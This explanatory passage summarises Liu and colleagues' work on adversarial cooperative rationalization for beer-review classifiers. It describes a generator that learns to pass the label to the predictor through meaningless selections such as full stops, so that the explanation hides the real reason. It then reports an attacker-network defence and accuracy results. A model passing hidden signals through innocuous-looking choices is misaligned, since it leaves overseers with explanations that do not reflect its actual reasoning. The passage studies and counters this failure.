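The selected text can be a bad reason even if the original data contains no shortcuts. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a positive beer review from which the generator selected only a full stop. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. But if the generator happens to select them more often from positive ones, the predictor can learn to predict "positive" from a full stop. Because developers train the two networks together for accuracy, training then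 pushes the generator to select full stops from positive reviews even more often.

Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10% of each review to show that a predictor can learn from meaningless selections. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little evidence of the reviewer's opinion. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised chance patterns. The experiment shows that a predictor can easily learn trivial patterns, but it did not measure how often a trained generator creates them.

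A full stop is also an incomplete explanation of the label. The generator reads the whole review, so it can detect the reviewer's opinion and pass it on through its choice of punctuation. The explanation then accurately lists the predictor's input but doesn't show why the generator selected it. TOKI would probably reject a full stop as unrelated to "positive", which would be useful here. TOKI's check would be less useful if the generator used ordinary words of praise as its signal.

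Liu and colleagues add a third network, an attacker that selects parts of a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. For example, if the predictor has learned to associate full stops with positive reviews, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections, so that it stops relying on such patterns. After this training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time, which is close to chance.

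The selected words also matched the words people had marked as reasons more closely. For reviews of a beer's appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, the share of selected words that people had also marked rose from 69% to 78%, and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%. Agreement with the marked words, measured by a score that combines precision and recall, improved in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, though Liu and colleagues ran each comparison with only one random seed.
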